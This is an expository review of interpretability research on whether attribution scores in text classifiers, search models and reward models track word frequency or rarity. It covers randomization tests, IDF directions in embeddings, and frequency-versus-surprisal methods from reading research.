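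$$\mathbb{E}\,|e \cdot g| = \sigma \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \lVert e \rVert$$

If one word's embedding is twice as long as another's, its absolute score will be twice as large on average, and will be the larger of the two about 70% of the time. Its signed score is equally likely to be positive or negative. So if rare words have longer embeddings, they will tend to have higher absolute scores even in a random network, but not higher signed scores. This is only a rough guide, because gradients in real networks can also depend on embedding length.

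### Results for text classifiers

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer, starting from the top. Randomizing the top layer alone brought the median similarity between the new integrated gradients scores and the original ones close to zero. The researchers explain that each word's score is a sum over the dimensions of its embedding, in which positive and negative values tend to cancel out.

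This is reassuring about signed scores, but absolute scores could still reflect how rare a word is. Suppose a rare word and a common word have scores of 3 and 1 in the trained model, and that randomizing the weights only flips their signs at random. The average cosine similarity to the original scores is then zero, yet the rare word always has the larger absolute score. The evidence is also thin, since the averages cover only ten texts.

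Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found far more similarity. They tested four pretrained models on four datasets, including film reviews and short biographies. They compared each trained classifier with a copy whose final layers had random weights, and with a second classifier trained from different starting weights. For each text, they took the top 25% of tokens from both models and divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either set:

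| Method | Overlap of two trained models | Overlap of trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. With gradient norms, a trained classifier's selections overlapped as much with an untrained classifier's as with another trained classifier's. For all three gradient-based methods, Zafar and colleagues combined each token's values by taking their norm, which discards the signs. SHAP scores keep their signs, which may partly explain their lower overlap.

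Scores can overlap heavily without being wrong. Only the final layers were random, so both classifiers still used the same pretrained model to process the text, and an untrained classifier's output also depends on its input. When Zafar and colleagues masked tokens in film review sentences in order of their SHAP scores, an untrained BERT classifier changed its prediction after 26% of the tokens were masked on average, compared with 49% when the order was random. The SHAP scores thus described the untrained classifier fairly well, although it had not learned to classify sentiment. A pattern that appears in both classifiers may reflect how each one uses the text, even if it doesn't come from learning the task.

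Input marginalization fails more clearly. Predictable words such as "hot" still scored near zero after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer. This is the nearest text equivalent of the edge detector, because BERT's predictions largely determined which words scored near zero. Those scores followed surprisal rather than word frequency.

Other methods that remove inputs do better on this test. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that they reliably passed weight randomization, though it tested them on images and tables of numbers, not text.

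### Objections to the tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that completely random scores do extremely well on weight randomization tests because they change every time. In their experiments with images, guided backpropagation did badly on weight randomization but did better than plain gradients on a test that blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output.

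A faithful method can also do badly on the test because randomization may leave much of the model's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues randomized layers of an image classifier with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. The classifier's outputs remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar. Transformers have skip connections too. Large internal values also tend to remain influential when the layers above them are random, for the same reason that longer embeddings tend to get larger scores in the example above. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects the scores, not to rank the methods that pass.

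Whether trained and random models produce different maps also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that in a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in the image. A trained model and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case accurate maps of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was less obvious. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random models, and highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

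Film reviews could cause the same problem for text. "Masterpiece" may score high in a trained classifier because it signals praise, and in a random one because it has a long embedding or is split into several pieces. The two maps would then agree on this word even if the trained classifier's score were correct. It would be easier to tell these two explanations apart in a task where common words determine the label.

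Sarpong and Commey conclude that a method should pass both randomization tests, but that passing does not make it informative. This is especially important for word frequency. Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 with rarity in both the trained and the random model, and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between the two sets of scores will be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the method would appear to pass even though its scores are just as strongly related to rarity in both models. An auditor should therefore measure the correlation with rarity in each model, as well as the similarity between their scores.

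### Models trained on random labels

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) built three datasets of meaningless texts, each with 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. The first contained random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops, and the second contained random sequences of full stops and commas. In the third, every text contained the same set of punctuation marks, each used once, in a different order. They randomly assigned one label to half of the texts in each dataset and a second label to the other half.

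The researchers trained BERT and ModernBERT, an updated version from 2024, on each dataset with ten different random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance level, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) between 0.33 and 0.55. They then applied six attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and variants of the two gradient methods that multiply the result by the input. For each text, they recorded only the highest-scoring token and its position.

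If the methods had no preferences, every position and every token would come first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, U) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + U)$$

Here $P$ is how often each option came first, $U$ gives every option an equal share, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. A distance of 0 means no preference. With two tokens, a 60/40 split gives about 0.09. The distance is largest when the same option always comes first, and this maximum depends on the number of options. It is 0.56 for two tokens and 0.92 for 20 positions.

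These are the distances averaged over the six methods:

| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

BERT tended to have stronger position preferences and ModernBERT stronger token preferences. Plain gradients usually had the strongest position preference. On full stops and commas, their distance reached 0.66 in ModernBERT, where they heavily favoured the start of the text. In the same case, integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

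To test whether chance alone could explain these patterns, Kamp and colleagues simulated sets of ten models whose top positions were random, and repeated this a thousand times. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the real models differed from one another significantly more than the simulated ones did. Individual models therefore had systematic preferences, although these partly depended on the random seed.

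The researchers attribute the preferences to the methods, because the labels gave the models nothing to learn. The methods that differed most from the others also tended to have the strongest preferences. But the preferences also depend on the model. On the dataset with "table" and "the", plain gradients had a token preference of 0.04 in BERT and 0.30 in ModernBERT. A model may also respond slightly more to one token than another without having learned anything useful, and a score that reflects this is accurate.

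Recording only the top token also hides how small the scores may be, because one token always comes first even if none has much effect on the output. A saliency map has the same problem if its software gives the highest score in every text the strongest colour. An auditor should check how much the top token affects the output before interpreting why it came first.

Two common measures of faithfulness failed to reveal the preferences. Let $r$ be the top token on its own, $x_{\setminus r}$ the text without it, and $p$ the probability the model gives to the correct label:

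$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r})$$

A good explanation should have sufficiency near zero, because the top token alone is enough for the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because removing that token lowers the prediction's probability. On the punctuation dataset, every method had average sufficiency between −0.07 and 0.00 and average comprehensiveness between 0.00 and 0.01. Plain gradients scored 0.00 on both, so these measures did not distinguish them from methods with weaker preferences.

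One would expect this from a model that can't do the task. If it gives each label a probability of about 50% whatever the text, removing or isolating any token changes those probabilities by almost nothing. Both scores are then near zero, which counts as perfect sufficiency but very poor comprehensiveness, regardless of the explanation. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating near-zero values on both measures as a sign that the model has not learned any useful pattern.

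In a second experiment, they trained the same models to recognize sentences that express causal relations, with words like "because" or "increases". Each text consisted of three causal sentences or three non-causal ones, and each set of three appeared in all six orders. If one sentence has the strongest signal, it should contain the top token in every order, so the top token should fall in the first, second and third sentences equally often.

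The models now had F1 scores above 0.98, and the preferences were much weaker. In BERT, the top token was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially in non-causal texts. In ModernBERT, the distances were only 0.01 to 0.03 for non-causal texts, and from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP for causal texts. The methods also ranked function words and punctuation highest more often in non-causal texts, which contained no causal words. When a text has no strong signal, the highest scores may therefore go to very common words.

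Neither experiment tests whether scores follow word frequency. "Table", "the" and the punctuation marks are all very common, and the researchers did not vary frequency while holding other properties fixed. The causal experiment measured only the position of sentences. The study shows that token preferences can appear without any relation between words and labels, which makes a frequency preference plausible. A researcher could test for one by replacing the punctuation marks with ten common and ten rare nouns, each a single token, and repeating the experiment with random labels.

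### A randomization test for word frequency

Randomizing all of a model's weights is a poor test for frequency artifacts, because it also erases the frequency information in the model's embeddings. With 768 dimensions, as in the standard BERT, random embeddings typically differ in length by only about 3%, and their lengths no longer depend on word frequency. An attribution method whose scores stop following word rarity after randomization might therefore still favour rare words in every pretrained model.

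Different kinds of randomization leave different sources of a correlation in place:

| Version of the model | How frequency can still affect the scores |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Rare words have more pieces |
| Pretrained embeddings, random layers above | Also through embedding length and distance from the baseline |
| Pretrained model, random final layers | Also through how the pretrained layers process rare words |
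| Pretrained model, fine-tuned on shuffled labels | Also through what the model learns from the shuffled data |

The second version suits artifacts that come from embeddings. It has a precedent in research on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with fully random ones and with models that kept only their trained input and output embeddings. They also replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred. In a test of attribution, this replacement would leave only properties such as position and number of pieces to distinguish one word from another.

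Pretrained embeddings contain information about both frequency and meaning, so a correlation between scores and rarity could come from either. An auditor could shuffle the embeddings among tokens of similar frequency, which removes most of the information about meaning but keeps the information about frequency. If the correlation remains, frequency is the more likely explanation. Shuffling the embeddings among all tokens should then remove the correlation, apart from any effect of how many pieces each word is split into.

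Fine-tuning on shuffled labels keeps the model closer to the audited model, but it can make the model rely on rare words. If a name appears in only one training text, the model can use it to memorize that text's label, and a high score for the name would be correct. An auditor should therefore check accuracy on the shuffled training data and stop training before the model has memorized much of it.

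A single randomized model is not enough, because results vary with the random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It recommends comparing a result with those from $B$ randomized models:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized models with a result at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

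With 20 randomized models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers trained on BERT's internal states predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better than classifiers trained on the internal states of 100 randomized BERTs.

To test for an effect of word frequency, researchers can compare how strongly attribution scores correlate with word rarity in the trained model and in randomized ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in the trained model and at least 0.5 in six of 20 models with pretrained embeddings and random layers above. The p-value is then 7/21, or 0.33, so there is little evidence that the trained layers strengthened the correlation. If none of the randomized models reaches 0.5, the trained layers probably contribute to the correlation. The model might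 then rely on rare words, or training might have produced larger gradients for them without making the model rely on them.

The same comparison works for a single word. Suppose "charles" has the highest score in the trained question classifier and also in 12 of 20 randomized ones. Its p-value is then 13/21, or 0.62, so its top rank is weak evidence that the classifier learned anything about the name.

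## When a model does use word rarity

A high score for a rare word is accurate if the model gives rare words more influence, as the TF-IDF classifiers discussed earlier do by design. A transformer can learn to do something similar. The most detailed evidence comes from neural search models, which have to weigh a query's words against each other to rank documents by relevance.

### BM25

BM25 is the classic formula for ranking documents by keywords. The score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

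$$\sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops helping, and $b$ controls the penalty for long documents.

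With $k_1 = 1.5$ and a document of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.43 for two occurrences and 2.17 for ten, and it never reaches 2.5. A query word with an IDF of 6 that occurs once adds 6 to the score, more than the 4.3 added by a word with an IDF of 2 that occurs ten times. If the document is twice the average length and $b = 0.75$, the fraction for a single occurrence falls from 1 to 0.69.

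Deleting a word from a BM25 query lowers the score by exactly the amount that word added, so occlusion scores would correctly rise with IDF.

### A transformer that resembles BM25

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, looked for a similar calculation in a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a document together and outputs a relevance score. They used a 12-layer version of MiniLM, a small relative of BERT, trained on web searches from the MS MARCO dataset. The model computes the score from the final vector of a special summary token at the start of the input.

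They began with pairs of documents that differ by one word. For a query about Quebec, the baseline document might be "Quebec is a small city in Canada." The altered document has an extra "Quebec" at the end, which should raise its score. In a second set of pairs, the extra word is only related to the query word, such as "Toronto".

To find out which parts of the model pass on information about the extra word, they used path patching. It tests one sender, such as an attention head, and one receiver, such as the model's output:

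1. Run the model on the baseline document and store all internal values.
2. Do the same for the altered document.
3. Run the baseline again with the sender's value from the altered document. Keep everything else at its baseline value, except the receiver, which the model recomputes.
4. Run the baseline once more with the receiver's new value, and measure how far the relevance score moves towards that of the altered document.

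A simpler method, activation patching, replaces one component's value and lets everything after it change, so it can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. Path patching let Lu and colleagues start at the output, find the heads that feed it, and repeat the test with those heads as receivers.

Four heads in the second-to-last layer sent the most information to the output. In these heads, the summary token attends to the words of the query. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), reports that the correlation between a head's attention and the IDF of the query words was 0.88, 0.80 and 0.78 in three of the heads, but only 0.21 in the fourth. The fourth head seems to favor more common words. The average IDF of the words it attended to, weighted by attention, was 1.46, compared with 2.70 for the head with the highest correlation. Lu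 and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to this preference for common words, but such a preference should have made the correlation negative.

An auditor who looked at the attention of only one of these heads could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which query words matter.

Earlier in the model, the researchers found two heads in which all the query's words attend mainly to its one or two rarest words. This attention had correlations of 0.78 and 0.83 with IDF. They also found 13 "matching heads", which detect document words that are identical or similar in meaning to a query word. Replacing the outputs of all 13 with their averages lowered the mean score of documents with an extra query word from 5.1 to −4.4.

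### Finding and editing IDF in the embeddings

The model still needs some source of information about rarity. Lu and colleagues looked for it in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$W_E = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the embedding space, $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that part, and $u_i$ lists how far each token lies along the direction. For the part with the largest $\sigma_i$, the values in $u_i$ had a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in the MS MARCO training data, so one number per token accounts for about half of the variation in IDF.

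Lu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by editing it. For the query "computer science department number", they made one document that repeats "computer" and another that repeats "science". They then changed only the entry for "computer" in the list, which moves that token's embedding along one direction and leaves other tokens' embeddings unchanged.

On average over many queries, moving the first query word towards the rare end raised the score of the document that repeats it more than it raised the score of the other document. Moving the word towards the common end lowered the repeating document's score. Larger edits mostly had larger effects, with small reversals at some sizes. In the head most closely related to IDF, the summary token's attention to the edited word rose and fell in the same way.

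The word stayed the same, so its meaning, length and number of pieces can't explain the change. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence about rarity than a comparison between different words. But the edits multiplied the original entry by up to 40, which probably moves a token well outside the range of real words, so ordinary differences in rarity could have a smaller or less regular effect. The edited word also appears in both the query and the document, so the edit could have raised the score by making the two copies match more strongly.

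Lu and colleagues checked whether matching and rarity are separate in the unedited model. The matching heads' attention had a correlation of only 0.14 with the rarity list, and signals from those heads had almost no effect on where the four final heads attended. This makes the second problem less likely but doesn't rule it out for large edits.

They also tried the edit as a safety measure. They inserted obscene words into documents and selected 17,537 cases in which the insertion had substantially raised the relevance score. When they edited the model to treat the inserted word as common, it ranked the unsafe document below the safe one in 80.4% of cases. Even with an edit factor of 1,200, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by only 1.39%.

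### Which parts of the evidence are causal

Path patching traced information about matching words. The researchers did not build pairs of documents that differ only in the IDF of a word, so the evidence about rarity comes from correlations and from the edits:

| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Four late heads pass information about matches to the output | Causal (path patching) |
| The matching heads are necessary for high scores | Causal (replacing their output) |
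| Attention in three of the late heads follows IDF | Correlational |
| The largest part of the embedding matrix follows IDF | Correlational |
| That part affects attention and relevance scores | Causal (editing) |
| The model combines matches and IDF as BM25 does | Mostly correlational (fit of a linear model) |

For the last finding, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the cross-encoder's scores. The inputs for each query word were its entry in the rarity list, its total attention in the matching heads, and the product of the two. On new query–document pairs, the regression's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25. On 12 other search datasets, with a separate regression for each query length, the median correlations were 0.84 for the regressions and 0.46 for BM25.

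The comparison favours the regression, which takes its inputs from inside the cross-encoder and has many weights fitted to the cross-encoder's scores, while BM25 has only two adjustable constants. The researchers did not report a regression without the rarity terms, so it is unclear how much of the 0.82 depends on rarity and how much on matching. The good fit is consistent with a BM25-like calculation, but the edits are better evidence that the model uses rarity.

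### Later work on search models

Lu and colleagues studied a single model. Other causal studies of search models have mostly examined how they detect and count matching words, which BM25 combines with word rarity.

Several of them build on a 2024 study by Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, who applied activation patching to TAS-B, a six-layer model that encodes queries and documents separately. They traced the model's response to an added query word back to four attention heads. Van Marken and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* and found that the original code had put a filler word in the wrong place in the baseline documents. After the correction, three of the four heads remained important.

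They then added the same query word up to 11 times. BM25 would raise the score each time, but by a smaller amount with each copy. In TAS-B, adding a second copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and adding the eleventh lowered it in about 39%. In the remaining cases, the influence of the relevant heads grew more slowly with each copy, roughly as BM25 predicts. Repeating a word this way makes the documents very unnatural, so some of the drops may come from the test rather than the model's usual behaviour.

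These experiments can't show how TAS-B treats common words. For each query, the researchers added the word that changed the scores most, partly to avoid words with a low IDF, and they kept only the 100 queries with the largest changes.

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, also reproduced the main result of the 2024 study. They extended the method to Spanish and Chinese data and to document length, and confirmed that it can trace behaviour to specific components and tokens. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) ranked the attention heads of several cross-encoders with a gradient-based method that needs less computation. In MiniLM, the most important heads it linked to matching overlapped heavily with the matching heads that Lu and colleagues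 identified. This overlap supports their account of matching but is not evidence about the rarity direction in the embeddings.

*ReAttn* (2026) describes a search method that ranks documents by how much attention a language model gives to their words, with an added IDF weighting that counts rarer words more. Without the weighting, irrelevant documents that shared generic words with the query received too much attention and scored too high. The weighting reduced the influence of those words, so rarity affects the ranking regardless of what the language model has learned.

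### ColBERT and the limits of rarity

ColBERT is a search model whose score is easy to divide among the words of a query. It encodes the query and the document separately, giving each token a vector that depends on its context. It then finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up the similarities:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i \in q} \max_{j \in d} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, removed one query word's contribution from this sum and measured how similar the new ranking of documents was to the original. They did this for 400 queries, each with up to 1,000 candidate documents. Removing a word with a higher IDF generally changed the ranking more, with a correlation of −0.4 between IDF and the similarity of the two rankings. This may be partly because ColBERT adds up the contributions of a word's pieces, and rare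 words tend to have more pieces.

Above an IDF of about 8, the relation was much less clear. One explanation from Formal and colleagues is that ColBERT may have learned that some rare words are unimportant, which is plausible because it ranks documents better than BM25. Another is that the candidates came from a BM25 search, so most of them may already contain the rare word, which would then do little to separate them.

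Their third explanation is that another query token may carry the rare word's meaning. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the token "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents, because its vector had absorbed information from its neighbours. Removing "shingles" from the sum therefore left much of its influence in place. The similarity between the rankings was 0.88 without "shingles" and 0.93 without "of", a surprisingly small difference. Deleting "shingles" from the query before encoding it would remove both the word's own vector and its effect on the vector for "of", and could give the word a much higher score.

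In ColBERT, an exact match also has a larger advantage over a match with another word when the query word is rare. This advantage rose with IDF, with a correlation of 0.67. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", it was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". Common words often match a different word. In a query about when the TV show *Family Feud* came out, "come" matched words outside the query, such as "july" and "released", 97% of the time. BERT already favored exact matches more for rarer words before any training on search, but the training strengthened this tendency for words with an IDF above 8.

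Removing a word from the sum is an intervention, so it shows how much the ranking depends on that word's tokens. But the correlation with IDF compares different words, and ColBERT could depend heavily on "hypertrophy" because the word has one precise meaning, without using any separate signal that it is rare. Removing words therefore can't distinguish reliance on rare words from reliance on rarity itself, but editing the embeddings, as Lu and colleagues did, can.

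### Learned weights that do not follow IDF

One might expect a search model that learns how much weight to give each query word to end up with something like IDF. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *SmallReason-ColBERT*, tested this with a ColBERT model of 32 million parameters, designed for long questions that require reasoning. They froze the model and trained a small extra layer that gives each query token a weight between 0 and 1:

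$$w_i = \sigma(W \cdot e_i + b), \qquad s(q,d) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \max_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The layer has only 129 parameters. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of 12 collections, the average ranking quality (on a scale from 0 to 100) was:

| Weighting of query tokens | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 19.61 |
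| Fixed IDF weights | 20.06 |
| Learned weights | 21.41 |

IDF helped a little, and the learned weights helped four times as much. But the learned weights were almost uncorrelated with IDF (rank correlation −0.02). In a question about Hadley cells in Jupiter's atmosphere, the common words "to" and "What" had weights of 1.00, while the rarer words "Hadley" and "Jupiter" had weights of 0.49 and 0.52.

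Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the layer emphasizes words that signal what the user wants, not rare words. The evidence that it doesn't emphasize rare words is stronger than the evidence that it emphasizes words that signal what the user wants. In the five queries they inspected, only three tokens had weights above 0.90, and one was the noun "map". "To" may also have a high weight because its vector contains information about the words around it, as "of" did in the query about shingles.

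Three collections of programming and mathematics problems account for all of the average improvement, and the average score on the other nine fell slightly. The IDF values came from the earth science collection, so the correlation might differ with values from the collections where the weights helped most. On a set of more conventional search tasks, the learned weights lowered the average score from 60.93 to 60.00.

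A ranking can depend on word rarity even when the learned weights are unrelated to IDF. Suppose the similarity for "to" is 0.80 in one document and 0.78 in another, while for "Hadley" it is 0.90 and 0.40. With weights of 1.00 and 0.49, "to" contributes 0.02 to the difference between the documents' weighted sums and "Hadley" contributes about 0.25, so "Hadley" would still largely determine which document ranks first. As with attention weights, an auditor should therefore not treat the learned weights as attribution scores. The result does show that a model trained to weigh words for search may not learn weights that follow IDF, even when IDF weights would have been useful.

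### Reward models prefer common words

Models can also favour frequent words. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give answers people prefer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

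They then tested whether a word's frequency in English predicted its reward. These rewards are the models' outputs and not attribution scores, so no attribution method could have introduced the relation. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words had significantly higher rewards:

| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
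| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment matters because positive words tend to be more common in English than negative ones. Positive words are also better answers to the "best" question, so common words would get higher rewards there even if the models ignored frequency. Good answers to the "worst" question are negative words, which tend to be rarer. Sentiment works against the frequency effect in that case, so controlling for sentiment makes the effect easier to see.

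The effect therefore remains statistically significant in most models for "worst", in half of them for "greatest" and in few for "best". These counts don't measure how large the effect was. The second analysis probably covered fewer words, since each word needed a sentiment rating, and a smaller sample makes significance harder to reach. Some common words may also be better one-word answers for reasons other than sentiment.

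Christian and colleagues found the result surprising, because a reward model should score an answer on its quality, not on how common its words are. They suggest that the preference may come from the pretrained language model each reward model is built on. That model learns to give common words higher probabilities, and some of this tendency could remain after it is trained to predict human preferences.

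*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes this more plausible. It found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and traced them to differences in the base models' log probabilities. The differences persisted when the researchers used the same data to train their own reward models from the two base models. The study concerns values, not word frequency, but it shows that a base model's probabilities can have a lasting effect on a reward model.

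If a reward model gives higher rewards to text with common words, replacing a common word with an equally good but rarer one will lower the reward. A faithful attribution score measured against that replacement would be positive for the common word. Scores would then be lower for rarer words, the opposite of the pattern in BERT, and this pattern too would come from the model.

### Consequences for an audit

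In cases like these, an auditor should report a correlation between attribution scores and rarity as a finding about the model. Correcting the scores for IDF would make an explanation of the MiniLM cross-encoder less accurate, and statistically controlling for rarity could hide the reliance that the edits revealed.

Relying on word rarity is a fault in some uses but not in others. Someone who searches for "symptoms of shingles" benefits if the search model gives "shingles" more weight than "of". If an employer used the same model to rank job applications, an unusual place name in the query could outweigh the skills the job requires. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers with common words could lead a language model to write blander answers.

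An auditor cannot tell from a model's purpose alone whether it uses word rarity, since MiniLM and SmallReason-ColBERT are both search models but only one has weights that follow IDF. If the model is open, the auditor can repeat Lu and colleagues' test by finding the direction in the embeddings that best predicts rarity, moving a word along it by no more than the usual distance between common and rare words, and checking whether the output changes.

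## Separating frequency, surprisal and attribution by statistics

Rare words tend to be hard to predict, so a measurement that rises with rarity will usually rise with surprisal too. Psychologists who study reading have worked for decades on separating the two effects, and an auditor can use their methods to check whether attribution scores reflect anything besides rarity.

### Frequency and predictability in reading

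*Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2024) illustrates the effects of frequency and predictability with the words "beer" and "cauldron". "Cauldron" is harder to process after "She purchased a" because it is less common, but "beer" is harder after "She stirred the boiling" because the context makes "cauldron" more likely.

*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) found that reading time rises by 2 to 4 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/1024 has nine more bits than a word with a probability of 1/2, so it should take about 18 to 36 milliseconds longer. The same regression also showed that people read frequent words faster.

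Researchers disagree about whether word frequency affects reading time independently of predictability. Some think it does, because people retrieve common words from memory more easily. Others think frequency matters only because it affects predictability. For example, people read "cauldron" slowly after "She purchased a" because few people buy cauldrons. If this second view is right, the frequency effect should disappear after controlling for surprisal.

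Many experiments have tested whether word frequency and predictability affect reading separately by putting common and rare words into sentences that make them predictable or unpredictable. Most found that frequency matters about equally in both cases, which suggests two separate effects. *Parafoveal preview differentially modulates word frequency and contextual predictability effects during reading* reports the same result. But Shain points out that these experiments are usually small, with 20 to 40 participants and 8 to 10 items per condition. The "unpredictable" words also may not be equally unpredictable. If "beer" has a probability of 0.01 in a sentence and "cauldron" 0.001, both look unlikely, but "cauldron" has 3.3 more bits of surprisal.

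Studies of ordinary texts avoid this by estimating every word's surprisal with a language model. However, a poor estimate can create a false frequency effect, as Goodkind and Bicknell (2021) explain in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*. If reading times depend only on surprisal but the model estimates it badly, frequency will contain information about the true surprisal that the estimate lacks, and the regression will give frequency an effect of its own.

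Goodkind and Bicknell therefore used a model that was strong for its time and checked how much its predictions improved when they mixed in word frequency. The best mixture gave frequency a weight of only 2%, so the model already contained nearly all the information that frequency could add. Frequency still had a significant effect on how long ten people looked at words in newspaper editorials, and so did a word's probability given only the two words before it.

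Shain's 2019 study found that adding frequency did not improve predictions of new reading data. The 2024 study used a better language model, GPT-2, and six datasets with more than 2.2 million reading times. Adding frequency to surprisal improved predictions in 10 of 11 comparisons, and adding surprisal to frequency improved them in 9. The two effects depended on each other in only one comparison.

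Readers may also forget some of the context, so that their expectations depend partly on the last few words and partly on general frequency. GPT-2's surprisal would not reflect this forgetting, because the model has access to the whole context. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found some support for the idea. Reading times correlated most strongly with a word's frequency and with its probability after the single preceding word. The correlation weakened progressively for probabilities based on longer sequences of words.

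*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that longer contexts helped in Spanish. The standardized effect of surprisal on reading time fell from 0.073 to 0.050 when the language model was given only three preceding words instead of 20. The two results may be compatible, because the Spanish regressions also included frequency and word length. A surprisal estimate from a short context resembles frequency more closely, so it correlates more strongly with reading time on its own but adds less once the regression includes frequency.

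### The size of each effect

The size of the frequency effect depends on what the regression holds fixed. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, show this with a small piece of algebra. Let $\upsilon$ be a word's surprisal without context, which is its negative log frequency, and $\iota$ its surprisal in context. The difference between them, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the context raises the word's probability:

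$$\mathrm{PMI} = \upsilon - \iota$$

If "cauldron" has 17 bits of surprisal without context and 5 bits after "She stirred the boiling", its PMI is 12 bits. A regression of reading time on frequency and surprisal can be rewritten with PMI in place of surprisal:

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 \upsilon + \beta_2 \iota = \beta_0 + (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\,\upsilon - \beta_2\,\mathrm{PMI}$$

Suppose each bit of $\upsilon$ adds 2 milliseconds and each bit of surprisal adds 3. In the rewritten regression, each bit of $\upsilon$ adds 5 milliseconds. Both regressions make identical predictions, so they fit any data equally well. The effect of rarity is 2 milliseconds per bit among words with equal surprisal and 5 among words that benefit equally from their context.

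Opedal and colleagues propose a measure of context that is uncorrelated with frequency. They predict each word's surprisal from its frequency and keep only the part that frequency doesn't predict. In eye-tracking data from 11 languages, surprisal and frequency had a correlation of 0.57. The new measure explained much less of the variation in reading times than ordinary surprisal. The researchers conclude that earlier work may have overstated the role of context.

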